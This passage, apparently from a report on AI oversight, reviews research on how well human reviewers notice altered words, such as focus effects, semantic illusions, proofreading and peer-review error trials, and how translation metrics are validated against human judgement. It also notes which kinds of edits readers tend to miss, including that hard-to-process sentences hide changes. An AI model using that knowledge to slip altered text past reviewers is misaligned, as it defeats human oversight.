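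Other people had rated the close replacements 7.7 out of 10 for similarity to the original word, and the distant ones 2.3. Both kinds were about as long and as common as the words they replaced. Listeners got credit only for saying what the change was, so they had to locate it.

| Changed word | Close replacement noticed (%) | Distant replacement noticed (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In focus | 81.4 | 91.1 | 9.7 |
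| Neutral | 66.4 | 82.5 | 16.1 |
| Out of focus | 56.1 | 74.2 | 18.1 |

Similarity mattered, since listeners caught more of the distant replacements in every row, but focus had a larger effect. It changed the average detection rate by 21 percentage points, compared with 15 for similarity. Listeners also caught close replacements in focus more often than distant ones out of focus, so a similarity score would rank those two kinds of edit in the wrong order.

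When "chair" and "seat" are embedded as separate words, their cosine similarity is the same whatever sentence they appear in. A sentence encoder processes the cleft construction, but contrastive training does not encourage it to treat a change as larger when the changed word is in focus. The spoken delivery may have enlarged the effect of focus here, because the speaker drew out the focused words to an average of 0.58 seconds, compared with 0.39 for the others.

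### Does focus change the effect of similarity?

The last column of the table suggests that similarity matters more when a word is out of focus, as Sturt and colleagues proposed, but Sanford, Price and Sanford found this pattern to be reliable only across listeners, not across passages. The pattern also depends on the scale used to measure detection. Within a row, close and distant replacements share a false-alarm rate, because an unchanged passage contains neither. The difference between their d′ values is therefore z(distant) − z(close), which is 0.46 in focus, 0.51 in neutral sentences and 0.50 out of focus. A distant replacement is thus about half a unit easier to notice than a close one in all three cases. Moving the word into focus raises d′ by about 0.7, if listeners raise false alarms equally often for each construction.

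Bohan and Filik, in *Perspective effects during reading*, suggest another reason for doubt. The apparent difference in how focus works could be a ceiling effect, because readers in the 2004 experiments noticed nearly all the distant replacements, so focus had almost no room to improve detection.

If the effects of similarity and focus simply add up, a researcher could repair the similarity score by correcting it separately for focus. If focus instead changes how finely readers remember meaning, the same gap in similarity would have a larger effect on noticing in some sentences than in others. Either way, a similarity threshold does not correspond to a fixed chance that a reader will notice the change.

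### Emphasis, difficulty and the reader's purpose

Italics can have some of the same effect as a cleft construction. Sanford, Sanford and colleagues (2006) found in *Shallow processing and attention capture in written and spoken discourse* that readers noticed more changes to words when they were in italics. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, Bohan's doctoral thesis (2007), reviews this research and adds that italics helped more with close replacements than with distant ones.

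Difficult sentences have the opposite effect. Sanford, Sanford and colleagues (2005), in *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load*, compared sentences that were harder and easier to process. One harder sentence, quoted by Bohan, is "The child who the psychologist talked to had hurt the woman." The easier version begins "The child who talked to the psychologist". Readers of harder sentences were less likely to notice when a verb such as "talked" became "spoke" or "listened". They also missed more verb changes after a full noun phrase such as "the student" than after "I". Readers still understood the harder sentences, so understanding a sentence does not guarantee noticing a change in it.

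Readers noticed fewer replacements in sentences that were harder to process, whether the new word was close to the original in meaning or distant from it. The researchers suggest that this difficulty makes the memory of a word harder to retrieve, whereas focus makes that memory more detailed. An editor could therefore make a change less noticeable by choosing a difficult sentence rather than a closer synonym.

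What readers notice also depends on their purpose. Bohan and Filik asked 32 students to read stories about two people from the viewpoint of one of them. In one story, about a cookery school, John is good at making cakes and Jane at making soup. Students noticed 49 percent of close replacements in details about their own character and 34 percent in details about the other. For distant replacements, the figures were 80 and 60 percent.

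In a second experiment, students read a long story about a house viewing from the perspective of either a house-buyer or a burglar. Among students with low scores on a test of working memory, those reading as house-buyers noticed 87 percent of changes to details that a buyer would care about, such as "spacious" becoming "roomy". Those reading as burglars noticed 52 percent of the same changes. Students with high scores showed no reliable difference. The groups were small, but the edits were identical, so a similarity score could not predict the gap among low scorers. An overseer checking a care plan for drug errors and one checking its prose may likewise notice different changes.

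### When readers catch nearly everything

When monolingual readers saw pairs of sentences in which the subject noun might change, they caught almost every change, whether or not the noun was in focus. They did so when "flower", for example, became "plant", "rose" or the unrelated "prince".

The task could explain this, because readers can remember a single sentence almost word for word, and a change that always falls on the subject is easy to look for. In another version, bilingual readers saw the first sentence in English and the second in French, so they had to compare meanings instead of wording. They caught more changes when the noun was in focus and when the new noun was unrelated to the original. Similarity of meaning may therefore matter mainly when readers can't compare the exact words.

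### Swapped words and false alarms

The detection rates given so far come without false-alarm rates. Pegado and Grainger (2020) measured both in *On the noisy spatiotopic encoding of word positions during reading*. They showed French speakers five words in scrambled order for 0.3 seconds, waited one second, and showed five words again in capitals. Participants repeated two digits aloud throughout each trial, which kept them from rehearsing the words. The second sequence was either the same as the first or had two neighbouring words swapped or replaced with new ones. Other trials used nonsense words.

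Participants missed 44.4 percent of the swaps and 23.4 percent of the replacements. The published d′ values of 0.49 for swaps and 0.80 for replacements look low, because I get roughly 1.1 and 1.7 from the average error rates, which include false alarms on about 16 percent of unchanged sequences. Replacements were easier to detect by either calculation, and the gap between swaps and replacements was larger for real words than for nonsense.

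A similarity score would correctly predict the direction of this result. As with the snake and the tiger, averaged starting vectors would score a swap at exactly 1, and people did find swaps harder to notice. Pegado and Grainger attribute that difficulty to uncertainty about each word's position, not to similarity of meaning. The experiment also used brief glimpses of words in scrambled order, whereas an overseer reads sentences, in which a swap can reverse who did what or produce an obvious grammatical error.

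### Accepting Moses for Noah

A *semantic illusion* occurs when someone accepts a sentence containing a wrong word despite knowing the right one. The best-known example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. Answering such a question is closer to reviewing a text without the original, because readers must rely on what they know.

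*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes the first experiments, which Erickson and Mattson published in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be distorted. Across four distorted questions, people who knew the facts still answered as if the question were correct 52.3 percent of the time.

Bohan reviews several explanations for the illusion. One is *partial matching*, in which readers compare some features of the word with what they remember and accept it if enough of them agree. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received messages from God, so a rough comparison doesn't separate them. Two other explanations have less support. Readers do not simply skip the name, because the illusion persists when they read the question aloud. They also don't appear to notice the error and politely ignore it, since they miss it even when told to report errors and are surprised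 when an experimenter points it out.

People miss closely related impostors more often, as partial matching predicts. Almost everyone noticed when the impostor was Nixon rather than Moses. Van Oostendorp and de Mul made a finer comparison, in which people missed 29 percent of closely related impostors, such as Moses, and 16 percent of less related ones, such as Adam. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gives a similar example from later materials. A question about the comic strip *Peanuts* calls Snoopy, a dog, either a cat or a mouse, and people are more likely to notice the mouse.

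These results are good evidence for a link between similarity and noticing, even when the original is absent. But the miss rate can also change while the words stay the same, because readers can learn to associate an impostor with its context. Van Oostendorp and Kok had people memorise pairs such as "Adam" and "ark" before the test. Misses rose from 30 to 44 percent for closely related impostors and from 17 to 32 percent for less related ones, so after a little practice people missed the less related names about as often as they had previously missed the closely related ones. A fixed set of embeddings would give each impostor the same similarity to "Noah" before and after the practice.

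### How well the wrong word fits its surroundings

Readers can also miss a wrong word because it suits the situation. Barton and Sanford told readers about an aeroplane that crashed on the border between France and Spain, then asked where the authorities should bury the survivors. Only 33 percent noticed that survivors are alive, compared with 80 percent when the story was about a bicycle crash. The wrong word was the same in both stories, but "survivors" fits an air disaster more naturally.

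Readers were even less likely to notice the problem when the air-crash story used the phrase "surviving dead", although the phrase contradicts itself. The detection rate was 23 percent, compared with 66 percent for "survivors" in the same comparison. Barton and Sanford argue that "dead" fits the scene so well that readers don't examine the phrase further.

A similarity score between the original and altered texts does not measure how well a new word fits its context. Surprisal comes closer because it depends on the context, but it measures how predictable a word is, and a word can be unpredictable yet strongly associated with its context. "Survivors" is strongly associated with air crashes, even though it is an unlikely word for people awaiting burial. *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings* (2026) draws the same distinction and uses embeddings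 to estimate how strongly a word is related to its context. Some of the studies it reviews found that people read strongly associated words faster, while others found no effect after controlling for predictability. Still, comparing a new word with its context has an advantage over comparing it with the word it replaced, because it doesn't require the original text.

What a sentence emphasizes also affects whether readers notice a wrong name. Bredart and Modolo found that 90.8 percent of people noticed the error in sentences such as "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", compared with 65.9 percent when the sentence emphasized the two animals instead. In a follow-up, Bredart and Docquier put either the wrong name or another word in underlined capitals. Detection was 86.5 percent when the name was emphasized and 68.3 percent when the other word was. Both differences are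 larger than the 13-point gap between closely and less closely related impostors, although the experiments used different materials.

Instructions also affect how many errors people notice. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans found that people missed 18.3 percent of illusions when told to be accurate and 32.9 percent when told to be both accurate and fast. Kamas, Reder and Ayers found that people caught more errors when they only had to look for them than when they also had to answer the questions. But people who only looked for errors also flagged more correct questions, and in a signal detection analysis the gain came from greater readiness to flag, not from a better ability to tell flawed questions from correct ones. By contrast, first asking a question that brought to mind a difference between the names, such as which sea Moses parted, raised detection from 58 to 70 percent. A question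 about what the names had in common made almost no difference.

### Slowing down without reporting a change

Researchers can measure a reader's response through eye movements, without asking for a verdict. Wu, Yang and Yang (2016), in *Eye Movement Evidence for Hierarchy Effects on Memory Representation of Discourses*, had Chinese students read three-sentence passages twice for comprehension. In one passage, a boy observes grasshoppers on the first reading and centipedes on the second. The changed word was in the final sentence, which stated either the aim of the boy's actions or one step towards another aim.

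Readers' first look at the changed word was 10 to 21 milliseconds longer, on average, than their first look at the original. Later differences depended on the passage. Total reading time for the word rose from 453 to 509 milliseconds when the sentence stated the main aim, but did not change reliably when it described a subordinate step (498 to 470 milliseconds). Both conditions used the same pairs of words, so the words' similarity cannot explain the difference between them.

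Wu and colleagues interpret the slowing as better detection, but they never asked whether anyone had noticed a change. Their comparison also mixes the effect of the new word with the effect of rereading. People usually read faster the second time, so the figures may understate how much the change slowed them.

Other researchers have tracked readers' eyes and also asked them to report the changes they noticed. Readers looked longer at changed words they failed to report than at unchanged words, but the comparison involved few readers because most changes were reported. Bohan looked for a similar response to missed semantic anomalies, using eye movements and electrical recordings from the brain. Anomalies that readers reported severely disrupted their reading after a slight delay. Bohan found only weak evidence of a response to anomalies that readers missed, and says it needs replication.

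How long a reader looks at a word is therefore a poor measure of whether they catch an error. A longer look may show that the reader's visual or language system has registered something unusual, but an overseer who hesitates over "8 mg" and then approves the care plan has still missed the error.

### From experiments to review

Most text-change experiments use passages of a few sentences, with only seconds between the versions, and tell readers to look for changes. Changes are also common, appearing in 60% of the passages in the spoken experiment and half of those in Bohan and Filik's first experiment. An overseer who expects few alterations and reads a whole report may miss more, as people do when they proofread long documents. But an overseer can usually reread a sentence, check a fact or compare the new version with the original. The detection rates above cannot show which of these differences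 matters more.

The experiments also cover a narrow range of edits. Researchers chose words that fit the sentence and often matched them for length and frequency, which removed many of the clues that make "bulky" or "warfrin" stand out. Their examples are mostly ordinary words and names, not doses. In the illusion experiments, researchers counted an error as missed only if the participant knew the correct fact, whereas an overseer who has never seen Mrs Hale's prescription doesn't know what it says.

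## What proofreaders and expert reviewers miss

In most of the text-change experiments, readers had seen the right word a few seconds before the wrong one. An overseer usually hasn't, and often has a whole document to read. Two kinds of studies come closer to the overseer's situation. Psychologists have asked people to proofread faulty sentences and essays, and a medical journal has sent its own reviewers papers with errors added on purpose.

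### Misspellings and wrong words

Swapping two letters can produce a non-word, as when "track" becomes "trcak", or a real word that doesn't belong, as when "trail" becomes "trial". In *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability* (2014), Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 48 people proofreading for the first kind of error and another 48 proofreading for the second. Each person checked 90 separate sentences, a third of which contained an error, such as "The runners trained for the marathon on the trial behind the high school."

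| Type of error | Hit rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | d′ | Words per minute, proofreading | Words per minute, ordinary reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-word ("trcak") | 89 | 2 | 3.05 | 299 | 327 |
| Wrong word ("trial") | 81 | 3 to 4 | 2.53 | 226 | 304 |

The people looking for wrong words missed more errors and raised more false alarms, so greater caution about flagging words can't explain the difference. They did worse even though they slowed down far more.

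Schotter and colleagues explain this by what a reader has to check. Readers can reject "trcak" from the word alone, because no such word exists. "Trial" is a real word, so they must also work out what it means and whether it fits the sentence. That can take until the end of the sentence, since "on the trial" might have continued with "course". The eye movements fit this explanation, as readers tended to notice non-words at first sight but often needed a second look at wrong words. On first reaching the error, they looked at non-words for 375 milliseconds on average and at wrong words for 330. Including later returns to the word, the averages were 513 milliseconds for non-words and 710 for wrong words.

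Readers missed "trial" in place of "trail" more often than "trcak" in place of "track". Both edits swap two neighbouring letters, so edit distance cannot separate them. A score that measured meaning perfectly would wrongly predict that readers miss "trcak" more often, because "trcak" is still recognisable as "track", whereas "trial" changes the sense of the sentence.

Sound also affects which errors readers miss. Schotter and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which readers missed "mail" more often than "mile" when either word replaced "male". Neither word is related in meaning to "male", so there is no good reason for their similarity scores to differ. Mouthaan and Vitello (2022), in *What impacts success in proofreading*, also list words that sound alike among the errors that are hard to catch, though they warn that there is very little research on which features of a text affect proofreading.

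The gap between finding misspellings and finding errors of grammar or meaning also appears in longer passages. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (2015) tested 24 younger and 24 older adults on both kinds of error. The older adults did as well as the younger ones on misspellings but worse on the other errors, especially when the passage was hard to understand. The study also reviews evidence that background noise makes people worse at finding errors of meaning but not misspellings. Readers seem to notice misspellings largely automatically, but they may not have enough attention to spare to notice a wrong statement.

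### Readers check for the errors they expect

Schotter and colleagues also measured how long people looked at correct words. In ordinary reading, people looked about 14 milliseconds longer at a rare word such as "alloy" than at a common one such as "metal". When they were checking for non-words, the gap grew to 45 milliseconds, presumably because it takes longer to confirm that an unfamiliar string of letters is a word. Checking for non-words did not reliably change the gap between a predictable word and an unpredictable one (a gardener pulling up "weeds" or "roses"). That gap grew only when people were looking for wrong words, from 21 to 75 milliseconds, and only in total looking time, which includes rereading.

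Proofreaders seem to have changed which properties of a word they checked, depending on the errors they expected. If they had simply read everything more carefully, both gaps should have grown in both tasks. *One page of text* (2018) found that people who checked a page for spelling took longer over it than people who read it normally, but understood less of it. An overseer told to look for spelling mistakes in Mrs Hale's care plan may therefore be less able to question the dose than one who just reads the plan.

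Readers' expectations also affect which errors they notice. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* (2016) reports that people found misspellings more reliably in words that were hard to predict from the context. When the context strongly suggests one word, a reader can assume it is there and barely inspect the letters. This complicates the use of surprisal to predict noticing, because a misspelling should have high surprisal even in the predictable places where people tend to overlook it.

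### Familiar text and one's own writing

A reader who knows a text well can compare an altered version with a memory of the original. In *Proofreading familiar text*, Levy (1983) tested whether this helps. Some participants read correct versions of short passages several times and then proofread versions with errors such as "ahout" for "about". Others proofread the faulty versions without having seen the passages before. The familiar group found about 10 percent more errors in less time, according to Burgoyne (2019), who reviews this research in the dissertation *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise*.

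Levy and Begin favour an explanation based on limited attention, in which someone who already understands a passage needs less attention to follow it and has more left for checking the words. Another possible explanation was that the familiar group had stopped reading and was only scanning for odd letter patterns. A later experiment by Levy's group counts against this, because familiarity also helped people find real but wrong words, such as "sail" for "sale".

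Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, found that people are poor proofreaders of their own work. Students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, they proofread either their own essay, another student's essay that they had first read in a correct version, or another student's essay that was new to them. The researchers had added errors to all the essays, such as "The best part of student like is socializing."

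Students found 7 percent more errors in the familiar essay by someone else than in the unfamiliar one. They found 20 percent fewer errors in their own essays than in the familiar one, and also fewer than in the unfamiliar one. When other students waited two weeks before proofreading their own essays, this disadvantage disappeared. Daneman and Stainton conclude that extreme familiarity causes the problem, rather than authorship. A writer who has just finished an essay remembers it so well that a glance at a few words brings back the rest, so the writer recalls the text instead of reading it.

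The explanation is plausible, but Burgoyne notes that nobody had rigorously tested it in the nearly three decades that followed. The benefit of moderate familiarity is also less certain than Levy's results suggest. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability* calls the evidence contradictory, since at least one other study found that people detected fewer errors as they became more familiar with a passage. That study showed people whole essays first but tested them on single sentences, which may explain the difference.

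What a reader already knows can change how many errors of the same kind they find. But a similarity score would be the same for the nurse who wrote Mrs Hale's plan this morning and for a colleague who has never seen it.

### Errors planted in medical papers

Proofreaders mostly look for errors that any fluent reader could recognise. Reviewers for scientific journals have to judge whether a study's methods support its conclusions, which is closer to what an overseer of a technical report does. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses.

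The study tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they must sign their reports. Neither condition reliably changed the number of weaknesses they found, and group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial at the same journal, with 607 reviewers and three papers. The papers were real reports of randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, and each had nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30 percent.

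Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, meaning that the method of assigning patients could have favoured one treatment. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who did not. Reviewers were especially poor at noticing errors about the study's context. A plausible reason is that medical researchers learn to check randomisation routinely, whereas only someone who knows the background can notice an error about context.

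Journals normally use more than one reviewer, but two reviewers can still miss many errors. If each finds 30 percent of the errors, and their misses are independent, together they find 51 percent. If they tend to find the same errors, they find fewer together, and both are likely to overlook the errors that few people catch.

### What training changed

The same trial tested whether training helps. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, a second received a package to study at home, and a third received nothing. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) gives the results for the next two papers.

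| Group | Major errors found, second paper | Major errors found, third paper | Recommended rejecting second paper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84 |
| Home study | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found nearly one more of the nine errors than untrained reviewers did. On the third paper, about six months later, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. About four in five people who took either kind of training had expected their reviews to improve.

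*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) combined four randomised trials of training, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although the estimate was imprecise and the trials disagreed. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (2007), Callaham and Tercier analysed 2,856 reviews by 306 experienced reviewers. Most aspects of a reviewer's background, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict how highly editors rated the reviews. Both studies measured editors' opinions of reviews rather than errors found, but Callaham had earlier shown that highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as poorly rated ones.

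### How far to trust the low detection rates

A review may not list every error the reviewer noticed. Schroter and colleagues suggest that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper. This probably explains some of the misses but not most of them, because reviewers who rejected a paper found more errors than those who didn't.

The situation was also artificial. The *BMJ* told reviewers that the papers belonged to a study and did not pay them, which may have reduced their effort. But some reviewers traced a paper to its published source, realised that someone had tampered with it and looked harder. In a letter to Times Higher Education, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary health care at Oxford, objected more generally that such experiments take peer review out of its social context and tend to confirm what their designers already believed.

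In Godlee and colleagues' trial, one group did not know that it was taking part in a study, and there was no reliable difference in performance between the groups. Awareness of being in an experiment is therefore unlikely to explain the low counts. The trial does not resolve the objection that reviewers would normally meet far fewer errors in a single paper.

### Readiness to flag

All the test papers contained planted errors, so these trials measure hit rates but not false-alarm rates. The rise in rejections after training could mean that reviewers became better at recognising bad papers or readier to reject any paper. Sending them some papers without planted errors would have shown which explanation was right.

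The proofreading experiments did measure both rates, but in unusual conditions. A third of Schotter and colleagues' sentences had an error, and the word "INCORRECT!" stayed on the screen for three seconds after every miss or false alarm. An overseer may go through hundreds of unaltered documents before reaching an altered one, and may never learn that they missed it.

Signal detection theory predicts how rarity should affect a reviewer. Suppose that a share *p* of texts is altered, and the reviewer wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible. In the bell-curve model that underlies d′, the best cut-off for flagging a text is

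cut-off = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′, where β = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The cut-off is the level of oddness above which a reviewer flags a text, measured in standard deviations above the average for unaltered text. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2.53, the figure for wrong words, and treats missing an altered text as just as bad as flagging an unaltered one. If one text in three is altered, the best cut-off catches 84 percent of the altered texts and flags 6 percent of the others. If one in a hundred is altered, the best cut-off catches only 29 percent and flags 0.1 percent, even though the reviewer is just as able to tell the texts apart.

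This calculation describes an ideal reviewer, and Schotter and colleagues did not vary how common errors were, so it shows the expected direction of the effect, not a measurement of it. The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to treat misses as worse than false alarms. If the reviewer treats a miss as 50 times as bad, β falls from 99 to about 2 and the hit rate returns to 84 percent, but the reviewer also flags 6 percent of the sound texts.

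Reviewers can also reach different verdicts after finding similar numbers of flaws. In Godlee and colleagues' trial, reviewers who did not know the authors' identities found about as many weaknesses as those who did, but their odds of recommending rejection were about half as high, though the estimate is uncertain and its upper limit is no difference. Callaham found that how often reviewers recommended acceptance poorly predicted how many flaws they could detect. How often an overseer approves text is therefore weak evidence of how well they read it.

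Time directly affects how well people proofread, but its link to expert review is looser. The people looking for wrong words would take nearly nine minutes to check a 2,000-word report, and six and a half to read it at their ordinary speed. An overseer with seven minutes could read the report but probably couldn't check it to the same standard. The *BMJ* reviewers spent nearly two hours on a paper and still missed most of the major errors. All three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the first two but found slightly more errors in it, though the papers differed.

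Most evidence on fatigue comes from tasks other than reading. Burgoyne cites a hospital study in which junior doctors who worked 30-hour shifts made 35.9 percent more serious medical errors than those who worked shifts of at most 16 hours. Tired reviewers probably miss more too, but the study counted mistakes in care, not errors overlooked in a text. It also can't show whether fatigue would make a reviewer less able to spot an error or less willing to stop and report it.

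### What a similarity score would register

None of these studies calculated embeddings, so they bear on similarity scores only indirectly. The dilution formula gives a rough idea of what the scores would have been. In a 200-sentence paper, with the same values as before (*c* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5), replacing one sentence gives a score of 0.99996, and replacing fourteen, one for each error in the *BMJ* trial, gives 0.9994.

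Those values assume that each sentence was rewritten fairly drastically, but many errors of method would need only a changed phrase. Under any common threshold, the damaged papers would count as close to their originals. Yet at least three-quarters of reviewers in every group recommended rejecting the second paper. The score would also be nearly the same for biased randomisation, which many reviewers caught, and an error of context that most missed.

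Whether a reader catches such an error depends partly on where they look. Burgoyne cites an estimate that proficient readers of English skip up to a third of the words in a passage. In one experiment, readers looked directly at 83 percent of content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only 38 percent of function words, such as articles and pronouns, largely because function words are shorter and more common. When another experiment matched the two kinds for length and frequency, readers skipped about 17 percent of each. Words that reverse an instruction, such as "not" or "no", are often short and common too, but neither experiment tested them specifically.

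Subject knowledge also affects what reviewers notice. Suppose the edit to Mrs Hale's care plan had changed her warfarin dose from 5 mg to 80 mg instead of to 8 mg. In a long document, either edit would leave the similarity score close to 1. A pharmacist would notice 80 mg because it is far above any normal daily dose. But 8 mg is an ordinary dose for some patients, so knowing about the drug would not be enough to catch that edit.

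## How a similarity threshold is checked against human judgement

A threshold such as 0.9 replaces a human judgement with a calculation, so its users need evidence that the two agree. Machine translation researchers face the same problem. Having people grade every new version of a translation program is slow and expensive, so developers rely on automatic metrics, such as chrF and BERTScore, which compare the program's translation with a professional one. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has tested such metrics against human ratings every year since 2007.

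### Agreement on programs and on sentences

For most languages in the 2025 round of tests, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then rated it on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that each of these translations received two sets of ratings. The organisers could therefore treat one set as a metric's scores and see how well it matched the other, which shows how much agreement it is reasonable to expect from a metric.

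At the *system level*, researchers average a metric's scores for each translation program over a whole test set and compare them with the average human ratings. At the *segment level*, they compare scores and ratings for single sentences or short passages. The results can differ sharply: in 2025, large language models acting as judges ranked highest at the system level, but three simpler metrics did best at the segment level. These were chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1, which, like BERTScore, compares contextual vectors. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and say it needs more analysis.

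The two levels can differ partly because averaging over hundreds of sentences cancels a metric's random errors, so a metric can rank programs well while being unreliable on any one sentence. System-level agreement is enough for a developer choosing between two programs, but someone checking whether a particular edit to Mrs Hale's care plan keeps its meaning needs segment-level agreement.

### How a few bad programs inflate a correlation

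For years WMT measured system-level agreement by Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) reanalysed the 2019 results and found that one or two very bad translation programs could account for much of a high correlation. BLEU, a metric that counts shared word sequences, had a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings of English-to-Kazakh programs, but 0.58 when two outliers were excluded.

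The most extreme case was YiSi-2, which compares embeddings of the translation with embeddings of the source sentence. Of the metrics in the study, it most resembles the cosine between an original text and an altered one. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.92 across 22 English-to-German programs, but −0.01 without the two outliers. YiSi-2 had correctly given the worst program a low score, but its scores for the other twenty were unrelated to their quality. An outlier can also lower the correlation. Among English-to-Russian programs, YiSi-2 gave one bad program a very high score, and removing that program raised the correlation from −0.77 to 0.13.

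Mathur and colleagues identified outliers from the human ratings alone, because a program on which people and the metric disagree is evidence about the metric and should stay in. They measured how far each rating *s* lay from the median:

*z* = (*s* − median) / MAD, where MAD = 1.483 × median of |*s* − median|.

They discarded programs with *z* above 2.5 or below −2.5. An extreme program hardly affects the median, but it would shift an ordinary mean and standard deviation, making its own *z* less extreme.

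Correlations calculated from only a few programs are also unstable. Among German-to-English translation programs, BLEU and chrF scores had a correlation of about 1 with human ratings for the programs ranked second to fifth, but about −1 for those ranked first to fourth.

Researchers who validate a similarity score can make the same mistake. Suppose a test set contains forty careful edits to care plans and two plans replaced with random words. Any judge and almost any measure will rank the two random-word plans last. The correlation between the measure and the judges could then be high even if the measure cannot rank the forty careful edits.

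### Comparing two at a time

Developers mostly want to know which of two programs is better. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, therefore took the difference between two programs' average metric scores and the difference between their average human ratings, and calculated

pairwise accuracy = (pairs in which both differences have the same sign) / (all pairs).

The study drew on 2.3 million human ratings of 4,380 systems. The table gives the accuracy of four metrics, including COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings.

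| Metric | All 3,344 pairs (%) | 1,717 pairs with a reliable human preference (%) | The 541 least clear-cut of those (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4 | 96.5 | 90.6 |
| BERTScore | 78.3 | 92.2 | 81.0 |
| chrF | 75.6 | 89.5 | 75.0 |
| BLEU | 74.6 | 88.2 | 74.3 |

The metrics agree with people most often when the difference is large. For the other 1,627 pairs, where human ratings showed no reliable preference, the implied accuracy is about 70 percent for COMET and 60 percent for BLEU, while guessing would give 50 percent. The human ranking of those pairs is partly chance, so not all of the disagreement is metric error. But no metric reached 100 percent even on the 1,176 clearest pairs.

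Accuracy also varied with the type of text. On 78 pairs tested with transcripts of parliamentary discussions, COMET was right 94 percent of the time and chrF 58 percent. A threshold validated on film reviews may likewise work badly on care plans.

WMT has since refined pairwise accuracy, which treats a near tie as either right or wrong. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), the official system-level measure in 2024 was *soft pairwise accuracy*, which compares degrees of certainty. For each pair of programs, a significance test converts the human ratings into a number *p*, which is near 0 if one program is clearly better, near 1 if the other is, and near 0.5 for a tie. The same test on the metric's scores gives a second number, and the pair contributes 1 − |*p*(human) − *p*(metric)| to the average. If the two numbers are 0.45 and 0.55, pairwise accuracy counts an error, but soft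 pairwise accuracy gives 0.90. At the segment level, according to *TASER* (2025), metrics also earned credit for predicting ties in the human scores.

The 2026 round kept soft pairwise accuracy for programs. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that, for sentences, the round correlated the difference between two translations' metric scores with the difference between their human ratings. The title of the findings, listed on Machine Translate's conference programme page, *WMT26*, describes compact open models as "competitive quality evaluators".

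The 2025 segment-level measure compared translations of the same source sentence. This avoids a problem with pooling different sentences, where a metric can correlate with ratings just by giving low scores to the ones that are hard to translate. Similarity scores have a comparable problem when documents differ in length, because an edit changes the score less in a longer document. The problem doesn't arise when comparing edits to a single document.

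### Planted errors

Ordinary translations may contain few examples of any particular error, so researchers also build *challenge sets*, in which they plant errors. DEMETR and ACES, two challenge sets for translation metrics, pair a good translation with a version that has a known error. A metric passes if it gives the good version the higher score. Nobody has to rate the pair, because the designers already know which version is worse. The tests of encoders with negations, antonyms and swapped roles work the same way.

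WMT invites research teams to submit challenge sets each year. The 2025 sets showed that metrics could give high scores to fluent text that had little to do with the source. The 2026 programme lists new sets, including an audit of how metrics treat omissions and additions.

A challenge set is an informative test of similarity scores only if the sound version has also been reworded. If the sound version is the original text itself, the encoder always passes, because no altered text can score above 1. An encoder can also pass by a very small margin, for example by scoring a faithful rewrite at 0.9701 and one with a wrong dose at 0.9700, although no practical threshold could separate them. The designers decide which version is less accurate, so a challenge set does not test which error a reader would notice.

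### What a narrow range does to a correlation

Researchers who call an edit subtle usually look only at texts with high similarity scores, and this restriction alone can make a good metric appear to fail.

Suppose that, across all kinds of edits, similarity scores have a correlation of 0.70 with noise-free human ratings. The scores are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and a researcher keeps only the edits that score 0.9 or above. This cuts the standard deviation of the scores to a fifth of its original value.

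A correlation of 0.70 means that the scores account for 0.70², or 49 percent, of the variation in the judgements. Other influences account for the remaining 51 percent. With a fifth of the spread, the scores' contribution shrinks to a twenty-fifth, from 0.49 to 0.0196, while the other influences still contribute 0.51. The scores now account for 0.0196/0.5296, or 3.7 percent, of the variation that is left. The square root of that is a correlation of about 0.19. In general, if *u* is the new spread as a share of the old,

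*r*(narrow) = *u r* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²).

Statisticians call this *range restriction*. The formula assumes that the relation follows a straight line and that the scatter around it is the same everywhere.

Noise in the ratings lowers the correlation further. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the edits, as opposed to accidents such as which judge happened to rate which edit. The correlation that a researcher observes is

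*r*(observed) = *r*(narrow) × √reliability.

If each edit gets one rating, and single ratings have a reliability of 0.3 among these edits, the correlation drops from 0.19 to about 0.11.

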